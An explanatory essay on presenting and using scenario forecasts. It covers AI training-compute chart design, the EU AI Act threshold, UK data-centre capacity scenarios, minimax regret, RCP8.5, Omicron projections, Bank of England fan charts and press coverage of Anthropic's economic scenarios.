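The builder can then label each path with the assumptions behind it instead of its speed. "Slow" describes a result, and a reader can't check it against the news. A reader could look up or ask about the supply of chips and the share of the world's AI compute that goes into one run. The labels should sit at the ends of the lines, since the legend did little to help the people who saw the climate graph.

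| Old label | New label, with the run's share in 2040 | Largest run in 2040, compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Scarce chips, one run uses 0.1% of the world's AI compute | 16 times |
| Base | Reference supply, one run uses 0.4% | 140 times |
| (new line) | Scarce chips, one run uses 3% | 420 times |
| Fast | Plentiful capital, one run uses 3% | 1,900 times |

The extra line, taken from the project's own matrix, combines scarce chips with a training race. Adding it leaves no single middle line for readers to take for a prediction, as they tend to do. It also separates the two assumptions, because two of the lines now have the same scarce chips and differ only in the run's share, which makes one end 27 times higher than the other. Readers who might have attributed the spread to the model can see that most of it comes from a decision by AI developers.

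The colours should change too. One person who saw the climate graph thought that red was "obviously bad", and Joslyn and Savelli repeat advice to avoid yellow, orange, red and violet because warnings already use them. The old chart showed the slow path in red, though a regulator might welcome that path. Four dark colours of similar strength would avoid implying that any path is bad, and lines of equal thickness would keep any one path from standing out.

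The builder can remove the grey shading, because it suggests a probability that they haven't estimated. Blurring its edges wouldn't fix this. But without the shading, readers may pay too much attention to the lines, as the students did with the storm paths. The builder can add a short note in the empty space that values between and beyond the lines are also possible.

Few people have a sense of how large 10²⁸ FLOP is, so the builder can label the gridlines of a logarithmic axis as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times Grok 4 and write beside them "each line is ten times the one below". On an ordinary axis 20 cm tall, with the fast path ending at the top, the base case would end 1.5 cm above the bottom and the slow path less than 2 mm above it. On the logarithmic axis, the slow, base and fast paths end at about 6, 11 and 16 cm.

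The logarithmic axis makes all the paths visible, but it also makes the gap between base and fast look about as large as the gap between slow and base, when in FLOP it is 14 times as large. The multiples in the table should therefore also appear next to the lines. None of the experiments above tested an explanation of a logarithmic axis, so the builder can't assume that such an explanation works.

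A dot for Grok 4 in 2025 lets readers compare the paths with a real model. It also clearly shows that the paths probably start too high, so the builder should say so or correct the paths before publishing.

The caption then has to explain what the lines mean and what they leave out. For this chart it could read:

"Each line shows the model's result if the assumptions beside it hold. Nobody has estimated how likely those assumptions are. The model keeps the same supply case until 2040, leaves out better algorithms, and assumes that a chip shortage doesn't change how developers divide their chips. The largest run could end up above or below all four lines."

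The builder can also state the main results in words below the caption, such as "If chips stay scarce and one run uses 0.1% of the world's AI compute, the largest run of 2040 will be about 16 times the size of Grok 4." Adding text has the strongest experimental support of all these changes. The others are reasonable guesses from experiments on different charts, and nobody has tested them together.

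A small test would be enough. The builder could show the old chart, the new chart and a text-only version to separate groups of planners or officials. Each group should first answer an open question about what it sees, because, as Joslyn and Savelli warn, a question that mentions uncertainty reveals the answer. The builder could then ask which path is most likely. The correct answer is that the chart doesn't show this, so if many people still name a path, the caption needs more work.

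## What do decision-makers do with scenario figures?

Regulators, power planners and ministers often need a single figure, such as the number of AI models a rule will cover or the gigawatts a grid must supply. When a forecast has several scenarios, someone has to choose one or find a decision that doesn't depend on the choice. Anyone who quotes only one scenario in a summary or headline makes that choice for readers.

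### Models above a fixed threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

The threshold stays the same while training runs grow. Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, 50 times the threshold. If the largest run grows 5× a year, it grows 50-fold in about two and a half years, so a model that barely crosses the threshold would have been among the largest in early 2023.

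As computing gets cheaper, many more developers can afford an amount that only a few once could. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) reports that developers released 30 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2022 and 165 in 2024. The European Commission's guidelines use the same threshold as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

A regulator who applies a fixed compute threshold needs to know how many models will cross it. Epoch AI projects that between 61 and 528 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, depending on the scenario, and at least as many will exceed 10²⁵. Under the same scenarios, a rule that covered only models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute would cover between 3 and 56 new models in 2030.

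That rule would keep the workload small, but it would also release some models from oversight just because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the released models would be no safer. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold, so scenarios can also help the Commission decide when to reconsider it.

### Where the UK's 13.6 gigawatts comes from

In 2025 DSIT published an evidence annex to the government's Compute Roadmap, with projections by the consultancy McKinsey. According to the annex's summary, the UK needed 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity in 2024 and could need up to 13.6 GW in 2035 if demand is high. The summary gives no other total for 2035.

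DSIT gives the lower cases further on, with 9.6 GW as the main scenario and 7.4 GW as the low one. All three totals include 2.4 GW of ordinary computing, so the whole difference between them comes from AI. A planner who read only the summary would know that 13.6 GW was a high case, but not that it was 42% above the main one.

McKinsey also modelled three levels of supply for 2035. Subtracting supply from demand gives nine possible gaps, in gigawatts, where a minus sign means spare capacity:

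| Supply in 2035 | Low demand (7.4) | Medium demand (9.6) | High demand (13.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (5.4) | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Medium (8.5) | −1.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| High (11.0) | −3.6 | −1.4 | 2.6 |

Supply exceeds demand in three of the nine combinations, but this doesn't mean a surplus has a one-in-three chance, because the combinations haven't been assigned probabilities. Supply and demand may also move together, since high demand attracts investment in data centres.

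The summary's other prominent figure is a possible shortfall of 5 GW by 2030, the gap between high demand of 8.5 GW and supply of 3.3 GW. In a methodological appendix, DSIT reports that McKinsey expects medium demand of 6.3 GW, which leaves a gap of 3 GW. The conclusion uses 3.3 and 8.5 GW again, so a reader who skipped the appendix would not learn that McKinsey expected the smaller gap.

Even the 3 GW gap depends on which supply case one uses. McKinsey pairs medium demand with "base" supply, but the annex's chart of *medium* supply shows 5.3 GW in 2030, which would reduce the gap to 1 GW. The base figure may come from the low case, in which planning delays and slow grid connections persist. That would suit an estimate of what happens without government intervention, but a reader could easily assume that "base" and "medium" mean the same thing.

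The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) states that public-sector demand for AI compute could rise up to 22-fold between 2024 and 2030 in the high-demand scenario. It uses this rise to justify a 20-fold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the UK's public supercomputing programme. The compute shortage is less severe in the low and medium scenarios, so the case for a full 20-fold expansion depends partly on the high one.

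The government also wants at least 6 GW of AI-ready capacity by 2030. If ordinary computing needs about 1.8 GW by then, AI demand would be roughly 3.3, 4.5 and 6.7 GW in the low, medium and high scenarios. The target is closer to the high scenario than to the medium one. This may be deliberate, because the government hopes to attract AI companies and the projections exclude significant growth in the training of frontier models. But a minister should be able to see that the target exceeds the main scenario.

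DSIT describes the projections as preliminary and not an agreed government forecast. That warning covers all the scenarios equally, so it doesn't help readers choose between 9.6 and 13.6 GW.

### The energy agency's four cases

A scenario's label can also disappear when one organisation cites another. DSIT, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA), writes that AI-optimised data centres should use more than 945 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2030. The IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI gives 945 TWh as the Base Case figure for all data centres, including those that do ordinary computing.

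The IEA published four cases because it was unsure how quickly AI would spread, how efficient it would become and whether the electricity system could keep up. The results for 2035 were approximately:

| IEA case | Data-centre electricity in 2035 | Average power over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Headwinds: slower adoption and supply bottlenecks | 700 TWh | 80 GW |
| High Efficiency: better chips, software and cooling | 970 TWh | 111 GW |
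| Base | 1,200 TWh | 137 GW |
| Lift-Off: faster adoption and fewer bottlenecks | 1,700 TWh | 194 GW |

The last column divides the energy by the 8,760 hours in a year to give average power. Power planners need this figure because a grid has to supply power at every moment. Peak demand will be higher than this average.

The High Efficiency case is useful for policy because it separates demand for AI from demand for electricity. A government could prepare for heavy AI use and still need less electricity than in the Base Case. With only slow, base and fast cases, it might assume that low electricity use meant slow growth in AI use.

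### Testing a policy without weights

Some decisions don't need probabilities, because the aim is to find a policy that works acceptably in every scenario. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, is meant for this purpose. It gives departments a common set of futures for testing their plans and does not assess how likely each one is.

Each of the five scenarios assumes one of three rates of AI progress: slowed, continued or rapidly accelerated. Two scenarios assume slowed progress and two assume continued progress. In "Slow Burn", for example, progress is slow, few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most harms. In "Open Frontier", progress is just as slow, but many more organisations use AI and the harms are harder to contain. The report treats limits on compute as part of the uncertainty about capability, so it gives planners context for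 compute policy but no compute path to copy.

The scenarios evolved from a set that the Government Office for Science created in 2023. The office started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed implausible ones until 13 remained, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Like the Centre for Future Generations' stories, these scenarios were chosen for their usefulness.

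The scenarios also deliberately leave out any new action by the UK government, so a department can add its own policy to each one and ask what changes. Treating "Take-Off" as a prediction would therefore mean predicting that the government takes no new action even as AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task.

The future may combine parts of several scenarios or shift from one to another, so a department that needs probabilities would first have to define mutually exclusive outcomes.

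A regulator could use the scenarios to design a procedure for reviewing AI models. For example, every developer could file a standard form, software could check the forms, and staff could examine only the models that raise concerns. This could work with 61 models or with 528, so the regulator can adopt it without deciding which number is more likely. But the number of reviewers it should hire depends on how many models appear. Hiring enough for the highest count is wasteful if there are few models, and hiring too few causes delays if there are many.

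The Government Office for Science makes some judgements about likelihood. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI, and the foreword says it is clear that AI "will have a profound impact by 2030". Yet in the Slow Burn scenario, AI brings minimal economic gains and less disruption than people expected. A department that took the foreword literally might give that scenario too little attention.

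### How much capacity to buy

Buying capacity requires a judgement about likelihood or about which mistake would be worse. Suppose a planner has to decide now how much data-centre capacity the UK will have in 2035, and that demand will match one of McKinsey's three cases. Each gigawatt that stands unused wastes £1 billion, and each gigawatt of unmet demand costs £3 billion in lost business. (Both costs are invented.)

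If the planner builds 9.6 GW and demand reaches 13.6 GW, the country is 4 GW short and loses £12 billion. This loss is the planner's *regret*, the difference between the result of the decision and the best possible result in the scenario that occurred. The table gives the regret in billions of pounds.

| Capacity built | Demand 7.4 GW | Demand 9.6 GW | Demand 13.6 GW | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
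| 7.4 GW | 0 | 6.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| 9.6 GW | 2.2 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 13.6 GW | 6.2 | 4.0 | 0 | 6.2 |

A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would choose 13.6 GW from these three options. If the planner could choose any amount, the best choice under this rule would be about 12 GW, where building too much and building too little would each cost at most £4.65 billion.

This rule, called *minimax regret*, doesn't use probabilities, but it depends heavily on the most extreme scenarios, so whoever draws the fast path would largely determine how much the country builds. If McKinsey had set its high case at 20 GW, the rule would recommend almost 17 GW, even if everyone considered 20 GW extremely unlikely.

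With probabilities, the planner can minimise the average loss instead. Going from 9.6 to 13.6 GW saves £12 billion if demand is high and wastes £4 billion otherwise. If p is the probability of high demand, the larger amount is worth building when

12p > 4(1 − p), or p > 25%.

The same 25% applies to each additional gigawatt, because its expected benefit is £3 billion times the probability that someone will need it, and its expected waste is £1 billion times the probability that nobody will. In general, extra capacity is worth building if the probability of needing it exceeds

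cost of a unit too many / (cost of a unit too many + cost of a unit too few).

If unused capacity cost £3 billion per gigawatt and shortages £1 billion, the required probability would be 75%. A data-centre company and the electricity customers who might have to pay for unused power lines can therefore agree on the forecast but want different amounts of capacity.

If the low, medium and high scenarios have probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, building 9.6 GW loses £1.9 billion on average and building 13.6 GW loses £4.3 billion. If the same scenarios have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, the average losses are £5.2 billion and £2.8 billion, so building 13.6 GW becomes the better choice.

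Planners can sometimes postpone part of the decision. Suppose they build 9.6 GW and pay £0.8 billion to reserve land and grid connections for another 4 GW. If demand turns out to be high, they build the rest late, and the delay costs £4 billion. The regrets are £3 billion on the slow path, £0.8 billion on the base path and £4.8 billion on the fast path. The largest is smaller than the largest regret for any of the three fixed amounts.

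The reservation also beats building 9.6 GW if the probability of high demand is above 10%, and building 13.6 GW if it is below 40%. Without the reservation, a planner who put that probability at 15% would build a different amount from one who put it at 35%, but both would choose the reservation if they could. The reservation works only if planners can recognise high demand early enough to build the rest, so they should agree in advance on what to watch, such as signed contracts for data-centre space.

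Real demand can also fall between or outside the three figures. A planner with a full probability distribution could apply the same formula to every gigawatt, but one with only the three scenarios can still compare the chance of high demand with the break-even probability, as in the earlier substation example.

### When a high case became "business as usual"

A scenario's name can make it sound likely, as happened with RCP8.5, the high-emissions climate scenario. The 8.5 is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases would cause in 2100. The developers built the scenario as a high case without climate policy, but many scientists, officials and journalists later called it "business as usual", which suggested that it was the expected outcome.

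Hausfather and Peters objected to this label in *Nature* in 2020. RCP8.5 requires coal use to increase about fivefold by the end of the century, although the world's energy system was moving in a different direction. It leads to almost 5°C of warming, whereas they thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C.

Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" affects decisions because people often estimate a policy's benefit by comparing it with business as usual. If they compare it with 5°C of warming when 3°C is more likely, cutting emissions appears to prevent more damage than it probably would. But RCP8.5 can still be a reasonable test for someone designing a flood barrier, as Lawrence and colleagues argued.

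Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 on different grounds later in 2020. They showed that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total, and considered it useful for planning to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters disputed their comparison for later years. A close match up to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100, because emissions scenarios differ little at first and diverge later.

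In compute forecasts, the word "base" can mislead in the same way as "business as usual". The base case of AI Economy Timelines, for example, assumes that investors keep making larger and larger commitments until 2040. A few years of accurate figures wouldn't show that its later figures were right.

### The Omicron projections of December 2021

As the Omicron variant of the coronavirus spread in December 2021, the British government had to decide quickly whether to restrict social contact before Christmas. Its scientific advisers published scenarios in which, without further measures, daily hospital admissions in England could peak at 3,000 to 10,000 and daily deaths at 600 to 6,000. News reports often led with the figure of 6,000 deaths a day.

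Ministers decided against further restrictions in England. Admissions peaked at just over 2,000 a day, and daily deaths stayed below 300. Critics treated the scenarios as failed forecasts, although the advisers had said these were not predictions.

The comparison is partly unfair because some of the scenarios' assumptions didn't hold. Omicron turned out to be milder than the Delta variant, many people reduced their contacts voluntarily, and the booster campaign sped up. A fair test would require rerunning the models with the severity and behaviour that actually occurred. Howerton and colleagues similarly separated wrong assumptions from model error in the American projections.

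But the choice of scenarios was also a problem. The journalist Fraser Nelson asked Graham Medley, who led the government's modelling group, why the group hadn't included a scenario with a milder Omicron. Medley replied that decision-makers were generally interested in situations that required a decision, and that the group usually modelled what officials asked for.

This reasoning makes sense for contingency planning, since a hospital preparing extra beds mainly needs to know how bad things could get. But a minister deciding whether to close restaurants also has to consider scenarios in which closing them would achieve little, because without them the harm from unnecessary restrictions hardly appears in the analysis.

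Leaving out the low-demand column in the capacity example would have a similar effect. The maximum regret from building 13.6 GW would fall from £6.2 billion to £4 billion. If a power planner asks a modeller only for cases in which the grid runs short, the scenarios will make building more capacity look safer than it is.

### The Bank of England moves towards scenarios

The Bank of England had published probabilities for decades before an outside review advised it to rely more on scenarios. From 1996 it showed its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with a dark band in the middle and lighter bands towards the edges. In recent versions the bands together covered 90% of the outcomes the Bank considered possible.

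Even the probabilities in the main forecast depended on the assumption that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected. The Bank's policymakers set those rates and might disagree with the markets, so the centre of the fan didn't necessarily show what they thought would happen.

UK inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above what the Bank of England had projected a year earlier. The Bank later asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In April 2024 he recommended dropping the fan charts, putting less emphasis on the central forecast and publishing alternative scenarios. He thought the fan charts had weak foundations and conveyed little to the public that the Bank couldn't communicate more directly.

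The Bank then gave scenarios a larger role. In May 2025, for instance, it published one in which weak demand lowered inflation and another in which high inflation lasted longer. Such scenarios help people understand how the Bank would set interest rates if events took a certain course, which a fan chart doesn't show.

Scenario figures are less useful to a pension fund deciding how much to pay for protection against inflation above 4%. The fund could estimate the probability of such inflation from a fan chart, but not from two scenarios without weights. That estimate might be poor, but the fund still has to use some probability to decide what to pay.

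The Bank also sets interest rates eight times a year, so it can correct a mistake at the next meeting. A grid operator usually can't take down a substation and get its money back. The Bank's reasons for preferring scenarios therefore apply less to power planning, where a decision can last 40 years.

### Press coverage of Anthropic's explorer

When Anthropic released its explorer in September 2026, journalists had to summarise three scenarios for the US economy in one headline. The builders gave none of the scenarios a probability. On the explorer's long page, Anthropic describes the model as a tool for thinking and warns at the very end that "actual outcomes may differ materially".

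Several headlines used only the extreme scenario. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) qualifies the claim with "could". The full headline of Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* adds that the economy "gets 32% richer while workers get left behind". The headline of Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* describes Anthropic as "seeing" GDP soar by 32%, although the article explains that the scenarios aren't forecasts.

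In the substantial scenario, which is closer to the public's expectations, GDP is 8.3% higher than without AI. Someone who read only these headlines would come away with a figure almost four times as large.

News coverage also changed some of the job figures. The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs in four years* (2026) opens by saying that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed. The article's own figure is 17.9%, less than one in five, and it applies only to the extreme scenario. The rate in the middle scenario is 4.5%.

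The larger fraction may come from a different result. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*, employment in knowledge work falls by 21.5% in the extreme scenario, though some of the people who leave those jobs find work elsewhere. The headline includes "One In Five Jobs Gone By 2030", but the article correctly explains that the figure doesn't cover the whole economy. Knowledge workers hold about 62% of US jobs, so a 21.5% fall amounts to roughly 13% of all jobs.

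Other outlets described Anthropic's scenarios as forecasts in headlines or captions. The headline of Rzeczpospolita's Polish report, *Wiadomo kto zapłaci za rewolucję AI. Anthropic opublikował szokujące prognozy*, calls them "shocking forecasts". Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* calls the results modelled possibilities in the text, but a picture caption says Anthropic "projects" them. The article also says AI would perform half of all knowledge work in the substantial scenario, whereas Anthropic writes that AI would be *capable* of half of it and that people would still do most knowledge work without AI.

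Three American outlets presented the figures as conditional on the scenarios. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* says that the researchers don't predict which outcome is more likely. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports the results for each scenario and notes that the three scenarios leave out recessions, advances in robotics and political resistance to data centres.

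In the Fortune newsletter *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) states that Anthropic doesn't say which future is most likely. Her own view is that the data so far point to a slower change like the arrival of the internet, and she supports it with figures on how many businesses pay for AI. Readers can tell her judgement from the model's results and accept one without the other.

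These few articles don't show how often the press makes such mistakes. But NDTV Profit and Business Today gave the condition in the article and left it out of the headline, and many people read only headlines. An explorer's builder could reduce the problem by putting the condition in the same sentence as the number, where it is harder to leave out.

NDTV Profit reports that in the extreme scenario, keeping knowledge workers' incomes where they would be without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP. A finance ministry can use that figure to test whether its benefit system could cope. But putting it in the 2030 budget would mean treating the extreme scenario as the expected one, which could be expensive.

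Readers may also infer how likely a scenario is from its builder's other public statements. The Romanian agency Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic* reports that the scenarios carry no probabilities, but it also mentions an earlier warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. Unemployment in the extreme scenario is 11.9%, which is within his range. Readers who know of his warning may reasonably conclude that he takes that scenario seriously, but they still can't tell what probability the economists who built the model would give it.
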